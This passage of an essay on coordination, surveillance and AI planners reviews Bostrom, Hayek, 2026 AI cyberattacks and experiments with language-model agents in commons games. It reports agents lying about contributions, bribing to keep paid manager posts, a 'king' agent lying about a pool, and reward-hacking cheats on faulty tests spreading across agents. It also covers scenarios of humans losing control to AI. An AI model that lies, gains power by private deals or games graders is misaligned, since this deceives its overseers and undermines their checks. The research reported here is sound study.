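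But $140 is an assumption about future prices, and the cost of the officers would depend on how often the AI raised an alarm. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, the stations would need about 700,000 full-time officers for one alarm per person per year, and about 250 million for one per person per day.

### Power over states

Making citizens wear cameras around their necks would not prevent a safe first strike, because governments would be the ones attacking. Bostrom thinks stronger policing at home could even make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest wars in history depended on modern states that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

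To enforce nuclear disarmament, the coordinator would need power over governments. It could order them to dismantle their nuclear weapons and carry out inspections, however intrusive, to make sure nobody rebuilt them. It might keep some nuclear weapons of its own in case a state tried to rebuild its arsenal. Bernard Baruch proposed something similar in 1946, but the states whose consent he needed refused.

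A germ that one person could use to kill billions would require even more surveillance and force. A single country that did not watch its citizens could endanger everyone, so Bostrom compares a state that refused on grounds of privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Baruch's inspectors would have visited mines and factories, but this coordinator would have to check that every government was watching its people and force the others to do so.

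Bostrom adds that the hypothesis does not require the coordinator to be legitimate. A single superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution on everybody else in an emergency. The coordinator would not have to settle other disputes between states, since his argument supports only the power to prevent devastation. Surveillance equipment is harder to limit to that purpose, because a camera that can detect somebody assembling a bomb can also detect somebody organising a strike.

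### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build any of this if they waited until a black ball appeared. A laboratory might publish a harmless-looking result, and a blogger might explain a week later how to kill millions with it. A worldwide monitoring system would take many years to build, and states can argue over a treaty for decades. They have still not removed the danger of nuclear war, although all sides have understood it since the Cold War.

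He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch the rest on, since a later government might. One safeguard would be to require permission from several independent bodies before the system could operate. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a cruder one begun in a panic.

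Bostrom writes that the world would need constant surveillance everywhere to have a general defence against weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make. He argues that his vulnerable world hypothesis supports surveillance and global governance roughly in proportion to how probable it is. People often read him as recommending these measures, but he offers no verdict on whether they would be good overall. He names several of the drawbacks, including permanent rule by a bad world government, and says he leaves most of them out because they are already well known.

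### Doubts about the danger and the remedy

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a reply to a draft of the paper, Hanson doubted that technology is moving towards easy nukes and warned against relying too heavily on governance to deal with extreme possibilities. The record so far gives him some support. Seven decades after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have had one, although Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get one. This record is weaker evidence about biological weapons, because the materials are cheaper and a weapon can reproduce itself.

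Hanson also argued that a world government might commit a kind of collective suicide. Suppose a person's mood changes every month, and he dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To reach 83, he needs about a thousand months in a row without such a mood. A world government meant to last for millions of years would need a far longer run, and its suicide could kill everyone.

One of Hanson's readers applied a human suicide rate, about 13 in 100,000 a year, to a world government. At that rate, it would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a century but only a 26 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years. Other readers replied that governments change their minds slowly, that no suicidal cult has ever taken over a country, and that the United States and Russia can already do terrible damage. A world government might at least reduce the number of leaders with that ability. How much Hanson's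 worry matters depends on the weapons such a government keeps, since it could destroy the world by mistake more easily if it held the last nuclear arsenal than if it could only inspect.

The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that most dangerous inventions have an antidote. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could protect people from an engineered germ without surveillance. Faster progress would also shorten the time between a weapon and its antidote. If the weapon is 10 years away and the antidote 20, doubling the speed of research cuts the gap from 10 years to 5.

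However, a vaccine must also be made and distributed after it is invented. If that takes another eight years whatever the speed of research, faster research shortens the dangerous period from 18 years to 13, and the weapon also arrives five years sooner. The defence must reach nearly everyone to protect against an attacker who has to succeed only once. The essay's response is to count an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to cancel the weapon. The argument works under that definition, but nobody can know in advance that every weapon has such an antidote. Vaccines and masks would not stop a first strike either.

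The essay is more persuasive about misuse. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet nearly every country pays them because farmers are well organised. A government able to watch everybody might likewise serve whoever had influence over it and do little about pandemics. Whatever its original purpose, it would have reasons to protect its own power, and Bostrom describes no way to make it give up its surveillance. The essay suggests that at least 15 per cent of the population might strongly resist such a state, and killing them would meet Bostrom's own definition of a devastation.

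### What the 2026 cyberattacks show

Computer crime offers a partial test of this dispute, because AI has made a harmful skill much easier to acquire. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known weaknesses. On 24 November the agency reported a marked increase in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model plan an attack, run ordinary hacking tools and try again when something fails. Many of these programs began as tools for testing a company's own defences. Attackers combine them with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

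Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security company Infrawatch found 8,105 computers running frameworks like Artex, the one attracting the most attention. Some of the operators may be legitimate testers, but the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex. The ability to carry out cyberattacks has therefore spread widely, as Bostrom feared. However, the NCSC found that the tools helped a typical attacker work faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but gave him no abilities he could not already have obtained.

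Ordinary defences still work when organisations use them. Martin quotes the NCSC as saying that good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though future tools may be quieter. The agency's advice includes limiting how many requests an account can make and planting false passwords that no honest user would touch. Both measures monitor only the system under attack, so they are much less intrusive than making everyone wear a monitoring tag around their neck.

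Many organisations don't follow security advice, so a defence can exist for years without protecting people. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's summary of its annual review, *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The government is trying to make up for this with automation. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes a five-year programme to build a national system of automated defence, and a pilot in which AI found hundreds of possible weaknesses in government software.

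A test published in December suggests that basic precautions may not be enough for long. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could break into a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the test did not show that they could avoid detection by a good security team. But if models this capable become as cheap and easy to get as those attackers use now, many more people will be able to break into well-defended networks.

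Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, told a conference on 5 December that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Britain could not prevent that risk alone. Metreweli called for an international agreement, which is far weaker than a coordinator that can compel states.

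Victims can recover from most cyberattacks. In late November an attack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have helped the attackers. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the investigation was unfinished and that benefits and pensions went out as normal. Some online services were still down a week later. A country can live with dozens of serious attacks a year if it can repair the damage each time. It could not do the same with an engineered plague, the case that worried Bostrom most, so a defence that is good enough for computer networks could still fail against a plague.

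## Experiments with artificial planners and enforcers, since 2020

Detecting attacks is a narrow job compared with running a fishery or an economy, which would require a central coordinator to know what people need, what they can do, and how they would respond to a new rule. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no central authority could know enough.

Hayek's opponents thought that a planning board could find the best use of a country's resources by solving a large set of equations. Hayek accepted that the equations had a solution, but he objected that nobody could fill in the numbers, which exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. For example, a shipper may know of a half-empty vessel that leaves tomorrow, but that fact would be useless by the time it reached a ministry's statistics, if it ever did.

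Prices let people use one another's knowledge without anyone having to collect it. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. But an open pasture has no price, so the herders who overgraze it get no such signal. Hayek's argument is therefore a reason to think that an authority trying to fix a multipolar trap may know too little, but not that the trap will fix itself.

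Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that powerful AI weakens this objection in two ways. First, it can record knowledge that used to stay in people's heads. A mechanic who can hear that a pump is failing has to be on the spot to decide what to do, but if a microphone and an AI model can recognise the same sound, headquarters can decide without him. Second, AI can compare far more information than any planning staff. Goldfarb explains in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that, in their model of a firm, both changes move decisions from local "entrepreneurs" to headquarters.

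Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find that the early evidence mostly fits. They also warn that political power may become centralised along with economic power. But even a very large firm buys and sells at prices that other people helped to set, so its success wouldn't show that a planner could manage without such prices.

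The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023), in a column reprinted in the Khaleej Times, took Hayek to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not handle truly dispersed knowledge, because some of it cannot be turned into statistics. He was equally worried that much of humanity might come to get its information from a few companies' AI systems, without any planner having decided on this.

### What people hide from a planner

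More computing power doesn't help a coordinator much when people have a reason to lie. Suppose a coordinator divides a meadow that can feed 100 animals between two herders, in proportion to what each says he needs. One needs room for 40 animals and the other for 60. If both tell the truth, each gets what he needs. But if the first herder says 90, he gets 60 and leaves the other with 40. The other has the same reason to exaggerate, and before long their answers reveal nothing about their needs. Soviet factory managers instead understated what their factories could make, because planners tended to raise a factory's target after it beat the old one.

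The coordinator could count the animals from a satellite instead of asking the herders. The herders would then have a reason to change whatever it counted, perhaps by keeping fewer animals that each eat more. An AI that predicts people's behaviour from past records has a similar problem, because the records show how people behaved under the old rules, and people respond when the AI changes those rules. A planner therefore has to learn how people react to its decisions, and researchers have tried to train AI systems to do that.

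### Planners that learned by trial and error

In 2020 researchers at the software company Salesforce built the AI Economist, which set income tax rates in a simulated economy. The simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. The workers and the AI planner both learned by trial and error, so each could adapt to the other. Some workers learned to reduce their tax by alternating between high and low incomes. The planner still achieved a 16 per cent better trade-off between equality and productivity than a leading formula from economics.

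Google DeepMind tested an AI planner on real people in 2022, in a project called Democratic AI. Players invested in a common fund, the planner divided the proceeds, and its designers trained it to win the players' votes. It won them by combining redistribution with penalties for people who gave little, according to Koster, Pîslar and colleagues in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024). In that paper, they gave a planner a harder task, in which the common pool could run out.

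The pool starts with 200 units. In each round the planner hands out some or all of it to four players, who decide how much to return and keep the rest as earnings. Whatever they return grows by 40 per cent, though the pool can never exceed 200. To keep it full when the planner hands out everything, the players must return about 71 per cent (1/1.4) of what they receive. Together they can then keep about 57 units a round for as long as the game lasts. If they all keep everything, they earn 200 units in total and the game ends.

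The researchers trained the planner like this:

1. Several hundred groups of people played the game under simple rules for sharing out the pool.
2. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate those players.
3. The planner practised on the imitation players and learned to maximise the total amount that they took home.
4. New groups of people then played 40 rounds under the finished planner or under one of the simple rules.

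The simplest rule gives everyone an equal share, and it fails for the same reason as Hardin's pasture. A unit that a player returns grows to 1.4, but he gets back only a quarter of that, or 0.35. Another rule gives each player a share in proportion to what he returned in the previous round. This rewards generosity, but a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, so he has nothing to return and is shut out for the rest of the game.

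| How the pool was shared out (40 groups each) | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | 5% |
| Half equally, half in proportion | 30% | 30% |
| In proportion to what players returned | 60% | 0% |
| By the AI planner | 65% | 55% |

Players earned about 150 per cent more under the AI than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three, and their earnings were more equal. The AI also punished players who kept too much, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then made them a generous offer, which gave them a reason and the means to start returning units again. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when it was nearly full.

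Koster and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that did much the same as the AI. It shares out a fraction (*R*/200)^22 of the pool equally, where *R* is the pool's current size, and the rest in proportion to past returns. A full pool of 200 units is shared equally, but at 190 units the equal part is only about a third, and at 180 about a tenth. People earned roughly as much under this rule as under the AI. When the researchers trained a new version of the AI on more data, it produced somewhat higher earnings than the rule but divided them less equally. Players found the rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. The researchers concluded that such systems could inform human policymakers instead of replacing them.

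The AI had a much easier job than any government. Its designers gave it a measurable goal, so it never had to settle what people ought to want. It could see the size of the pool and everything each player returned. It had no rival planner, and players who disliked it could neither leave for another group nor overthrow it. The imitation players predicted real people's behaviour remarkably well, but this does little to answer Hayek, because each person chose only one number per round and had no useful information about the pool that the planner lacked.

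### Language-model agents under a manager

Experiments with language-model agents relax some of these conditions. A model such as GPT or Claude is given a description of the situation and chooses what one participant will do. Without help, these agents often do badly. In GovSim, a widely used simulation of a shared resource, most groups of agents fail to preserve the resource, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026).

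In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play much the same game as the people in Nicklisch and colleagues' experiment. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and the common fund grew by 60 per cent, so a token put into the fund returned only 0.32 to the agent that gave it. In some groups, one agent was a manager that could see what each of the others gave. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens on punishment, each of which took 3 from the target, and up to another 10 on rewards.

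A worker gains 13.6 by keeping all 20 tokens. The manager can take 30 from a single free rider, which is more than enough to deter it. But if all four workers keep their tokens, the manager can take only 7.5 from each, which is less than each gains. Punishment alone therefore works well once most of the group is cooperating, but poorly if nobody is.

In the most striking result, groups of Grok agents cooperated 16 per cent of the time without a manager and 100 per cent with one. But only the agents with a manager could talk to each other. In another experiment, talking without a manager raised Grok's cooperation to 95 per cent and Qwen's to 62 per cent, which is within the range of 56 to 76 per cent that Qwen reached under various kinds of manager. So talking may explain most of the improvement for both models.

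A fairer comparison comes from groups that mixed different models and let all the agents communicate. With an elected manager, these groups cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by between 9 and 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen, and hardly changed in the one mixture without it. An enforcer was therefore useful where some of the agents were inclined to cheat. These figures are generous, because Seyedin and colleagues counted an agent as cooperating if it gave any tokens at all. They also ran each condition only a few times.

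The managers also brought problems of their own:

- Under a manager, Qwen gave more but continued to lie about how much it would give.
- When the manager's job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round, five of the six models offered private deals to get or keep it. Only two had done so when it was unpaid. The agents kept just 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace.
- When nobody could see who had punished whom, GPT-4o, Claude and Grok, which had been completely honest under open punishment, began to break some of their promises.
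- Groups could vote their manager out every five rounds but rarely did. Groups made up of a single model never replaced one in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. The opposition usually split its votes among several candidates.

Koster's players had no way to remove the planner. These agents did have one, and it made little difference.

### A dictator in a failing fishery

An enforcer may be most tempting in an emergency. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested this with five agents who share a fishery and each need seven fish a round. They can propose laws, written as short computer programs, that might limit catches, tax the agents or exile one of them. Any law that a majority accepts takes effect automatically.

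When fish were plentiful, this form of self-government seemed to help. In 30 of 40 runs, nobody starved during the 12 rounds, compared with 21 of 40 when groups could talk but not make laws. The difference could be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm adjusted for the number of comparisons.

In the harshest version, the sustainable catch falls to 28 fish, enough for four agents but not five. Groups that voted on their laws survived without starvation in only 1 run of 40. The agents often proposed exiling someone but almost always rejected the idea. When Rehm let one agent pass laws alone, every exile law passed, but only 6 of 40 groups survived, an improvement that might also be due to chance. Letting the agents reason longer before they proposed and voted, or starting them with a reserve of 100 units, raised the number of surviving groups to 11.

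Rehm did not count exile as starvation, so a group could succeed by throwing out one of its members. All 11 successes with longer reasoning involved shrinking the group, whereas 10 of the 11 successes with a reserve kept all five agents. The dictator removed the voters' veto but did not make anyone better at deciding what to do. Removing a member early may also have helped. Groups that did so in the first three rounds all survived, while those that waited until the seventh round or later nearly always failed, though healthier groups may have acted sooner.

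The voters' reluctance also depended on how a law looked on the ballot. When Rehm put one exile law to a vote many times, it received 8 per cent support if the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55 per cent if the removal came later and the preview named nobody. The gap remained when voters could read the full program. A government could exploit this to pass a harsh law.

### Enforcement by fixed rules

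A central enforcer can apply published rules instead of using its own judgement. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used a program of this kind to stop two AI-run firms from colluding in a simulated market. The firms sell two products, and without enforcement they often divide the market by taking one each, which leaves little competition. Here the trap benefits the public, because each firm would earn more if both competed less, and the enforcer's job is to keep them competing.

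The program monitors the quantities each firm sells. If the pattern suggests collusion, it warns the firms, then fines them, and finally suspends them. Firms that behave well can return to good standing. Severe collusion fell from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent. Telling the firms in writing not to collude, without penalties, produced no reliable improvement.

But the program checked for concentrated markets and specialised firms, and the researchers used the same two features to measure collusion. If a firm learned to keep both just below the level that triggered a fine, the results would not have shown it colluding, even if its customers were no better off. The enforcer's designers also knew in advance what kind of collusion to expect, which real regulators often don't.

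### Coordinators with other aims

All these enforcers had a reason to help the group, or rules that made them do so. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) studies powerful agents with no such duty. Four agents take money from a pool of $120, and whatever is left doubles after each round, up to the original $120. Together they can take up to $60 a round without shrinking the pool. A "boss" has the same limit as everyone else but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In one version, the king also tells the others how much is in the pool, and may lie.

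| Who shares the pool | Runs in which it lasted 12 rounds (average of six models) |
|---|---|
| Four equals | 90% |
| Three workers and a boss | 47% |
| Three peasants and a king | 23% |
| Three peasants and a king who can lie about the pool | 13% |

GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run among equals and every run with a boss, but in no run with a king. GPT-4o's king ruined the pool only when it could lie. Borah's king can take from the pool but cannot punish anyone for overusing it, so it is not a coordinator in the usual sense. But the experiment shows how much harm a powerful party can do when it has the same selfish incentives as everyone else.

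In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) varied a leader's aims. The leader could propose a policy for a shared resource and lead the discussion, but the other agents did not have to obey. Groups of eight GPT-4o agents harvested 118 units in total without a leader. Under a leader told to care about the group, they harvested 221, and the resource survived in 9 runs out of 10. Under a leader told to outdo the others, they harvested 101, and the resource never survived. That leader took about seven times as much per round as the group-minded one. Groups that could choose among different kinds of leader harvested 179 on average and usually voted for candidates who cared about the group.

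### How far the agents resemble people

AI agents may not respond to punishment as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares the two in a game where players can pay to punish one another. The chance to punish raised people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the agents'. People also often retaliate against those who punish them, but the agents showed almost no sign of doing so.

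When agents design their own rules, they seem to prefer central enforcement. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules to adopt. They proposed many penalties, all to be imposed by an overseer or the system itself, and never suggested that one agent should give up its own resources to punish another. This may be sensible because, as *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) points out, punishing others is a burden that everyone would rather leave to somebody else.

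Agents can also do well without anyone in charge of them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that in one-off games such as the prisoner's dilemma, six models together achieved only 7 per cent of what they could have gained by cooperating. They achieved about 70 per cent when they could choose to let a neutral mediator act for them, and 80 per cent with contracts that paid agents for cooperating. But the experimenters guaranteed that the mediator would act as promised and that the contracts would pay out. In real life somebody would have to guarantee this, though it need not be a single ruler.

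### Cheating that spread after it was caught

Catching cheaters does not always stop others from copying them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, recording the design and predictions of each beforehand. "Reward hacking" means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with several tests, one of which contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were told not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task. An agent could cheat by writing a program that detected the faulty test and gave its wrong answer, but otherwise solved the problem correctly.

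Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could see the code their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic checker had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. The checker accepted every cheat that passed the tests and rejected every honest solution, which in Ostrom's herding example would mean punishing only the herders who followed the rules.

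Cheating continued even with a better checker. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and correctly rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, about a third of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record (59 of 172) went on to cheat. The reviewer was far more accurate than Ostrom's herders would have needed, but a rejection is a weak penalty, and agents could still learn from the record how to pass the faulty test. In another experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

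Cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had also been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, a single planted cheat had spread to 30 per cent of agents three rounds later. But none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on the next problem.

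Vaid used only programming problems, planted the first cheat in most experiments, and ran most experiments on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. That may reflect its training, but the result doesn't extend to all Claude models. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

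Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early enough. If the checker had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated even after a teammate pointed out the faulty test and repeated the rule. If nobody had yet labelled the cheat, only 20 per cent cheated after the same warning. In another test with no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate do it. One warning reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

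## Coordination without a dominant power, since 2021

Cheating spread among Vaid's agents although nobody had organised it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch had already described a far larger failure of this kind in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Humanity dies out in his stories, and no single person, company or machine is the cause. The main one, which he calls the Production Web, goes like this:

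1. Technology companies sell software that can manage a business, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work.
2. Companies that use it make decisions and deals faster. The others fall behind, so almost every company adopts it.
3. Automated construction, materials and manufacturing companies trade mostly with each other, until they need nothing from the rest of the economy.
4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all of these companies' workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
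5. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. They also struggle to prove any harm in court, because goods are plentiful and cheap.
6. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are dangerous, people depend on them and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up or ruin things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes who does what, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries attract the companies with looser rules and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their own rules or lose influence.

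Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than persuading one person to leave it. Critch thinks the same may apply to AI. Fixing or shutting down one company's system does little if competition leads another company to replace it, so people also need to reduce the competition.

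The story has an obvious gap, because a company that really served its shareholders would not use up their oxygen. Critch says the companies' true goals are hidden in networks of parameters that nobody understands, so his machines are not clearly obedient. With obedient machines, the story can work only as a version of Hardin's pasture, in which each company does a small part of the damage and its owners gain more from its output than they lose from its pollution. But those owners would also have obedient and very capable AIs to warn them and help them negotiate a limit. Their failure to agree on one and enforce it in time is therefore much less certain than the story suggests.

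### Losing influence while every machine obeys

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if every AI did what its owner asked. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Voting and consumer choice also help, but would lose much of their force if that need disappeared.

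In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep human staff lose business to those that don't. As wages shrink, people have less influence over what companies produce. This can start before AI can do the work, because neither employers nor workers want to spend years building skills that AI may soon make worthless.

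Governments need people as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues note that states funded by oil have less reason to listen to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and automated police would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Hobbes trusted the king to look after his subjects because the king needed them to be strong and prosperous, but a government that relied on AI for its revenue and police would no longer have that need.

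Kulveit and colleagues argue that an unhealthy economy can influence the government that is expected to correct it, since rich companies lobby governments and pay for advertising that changes public opinion. Some remedies could also create new problems. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people can buy what they need, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs them.

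People might still be much richer than today, even as they decide less and less. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish that outcome from a worse one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

The proposed remedies include mandatory human oversight of important decisions and higher taxes on AI revenue. Both reduce output somewhat, so a country that adopts them when others don't falls behind, as Bostrom's taxing power does. The strongest economies might then be those whose citizens have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

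In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. They show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often fought over new technology and changed how it developed. He adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A false rumour that a bank is failing can cause the withdrawals that ruin it, and fear of advanced AI could set off major conflicts before the AI exists.

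The criticism is fair, and resistance would probably work best early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting. But when a protest movement wins in one country, that country changes its policy and still faces the same competition. To change that competition, the movement has to win in most of the leading countries at about the same time, or persuade their governments to act together.

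### Three ways to avoid a future nobody chose

Competition has changed how humanity lives before, against most people's wishes. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives the example of farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition again takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

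Assadi sees three things that could prevent it:

- A world government could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but that people don't want.
- Strong coordination among many independent parties could do the same. Examples on a smaller scale are the fishers of Alanya and the international campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.
- A strong advantage for defence over attack would let each community ignore its competitors. Some people in the Andaman Islands kept hunting and gathering because, for a long time, farmers had no ships that could reach them.

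If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, its probability must be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

The table shows the result for some invented inputs.

| No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defence | Probability of an evolutionary future is at least |
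|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 34% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| 70% | 70% | 5% | 2.5% |

If the three inputs are equal, each has to be about 21 per cent or lower for the result to fall below 1 per cent. Someone who dismisses the danger therefore has to be fairly confident about all three safeguards or almost certain of one. Assadi does not defend any particular estimate.

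The true figure could be higher than the product, because a world government might exist and do nothing about the competition, or break up after a million years and leave most of the future to its successors. It could also be lower, because humanity might die out or lose control to AI before competition has run its course. If the chance of that is 20 per cent, the 34 per cent in the table falls to 27 per cent.

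The inputs also affect one another. Distrust that prevents governments from merging may prevent them from cooperating, so anyone who expects no world government should probably be more pessimistic about coordination. But strong defence makes the world harder to conquer and might be why no world government exists, so the same expectation may justify more optimism about defence.

Modern life offers some evidence against Assadi's worry. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and cheap energy would help them compete. Assadi answers that people can make such choices because they are unusually rich and because technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate the losers. Both conditions may end if growth and invention eventually slow down.

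### Letting a mediator play

Strong coordination needs a way to make promises believable. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) studied a mediator, a reliable party that can ask people for the right to act on their behalf and then follows a plan fixed beforehand. The mediator cannot force anyone to grant that right, and those who refuse act for themselves.

Suppose Ostrom's two herders can each hand control of their animals to a mediator whose plan is published. If both delegate, the mediator limits grazing for both. If only one does, it overgrazes on his behalf.

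| His choice | Neighbour delegates | Neighbour restrains himself | Neighbour overgrazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| Restrain himself | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| Overgraze | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and much better if the neighbour delegates too. A herder can no longer make 11 by taking advantage of a neighbour who has delegated, because the mediator responds by overgrazing. Both herders can therefore delegate and make 10 each without anyone imposing a fine. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes Monderer and Tennenholtz's general result that, in any game that treats all its players alike, some mediator can make it rational for everyone to delegate and produce the highest total payoff available that way.

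But the herders can also remain stuck. If both overgraze, neither gains by delegating first, since he gets 0 either way. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediators, payment contracts and long-term relationships can all make cooperation rational, but they point out that universal cheating also remains a stable outcome.

In their experiments with language models, the agents designed the mediators themselves and voted on which to use. The researchers also simulated a population in which users kept switching to the models that earned the most. This competition reduced the gains from cooperation from 7 to 2 per cent of what was possible without a mediator, but raised them from 70 to 100 per cent with one. The selection that ended art on Alexander's island can therefore favour cooperation if the rules reward it.

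Agents who met the same partner repeatedly did almost as well without outside help, achieving between 59 and 99 per cent. When partners changed every round and agents saw only a record of each other's past behaviour, they achieved between 23 and 32 per cent. So the results are most encouraging for small groups whose members keep dealing with each other.

Larger groups make the mediator's plan harder to choose. Suppose ten herders share a meadow, and each of them who overgrazes gains 1 unit and costs the other nine a total of 11, divided equally. They all make 10 if everyone holds back and 0 if nobody does. The mediator needs a rule for how many herders must delegate before it limits their grazing. (The example is an extension of Ostrom's game and not taken from the research on mediators.)

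| Herders who must delegate | Profit of each who delegates | Profit of each who stays out |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 10 | no one gains by staying out |
| 9 | 8.8 | 11 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.1 |

If the mediator requires all ten herders to delegate, nobody can profit from refusing, but one stubborn, confused or hostile herder can ruin the meadow for everyone. If it requires only nine, the arrangement survives one refusal, but every herder would like to be the one who refuses. The other nine would still rather continue, because they would get nothing if they gave up.

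A mediator can also help people cooperate at others' expense. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) warns that the systems through which people delegate decisions to AI agents and platforms could make tacit coordination easier as well as improve prices. If competing shops let one program set their prices, the program could keep all the prices high without the shops having to discuss them.

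### Readable code, deposits and treaty bots

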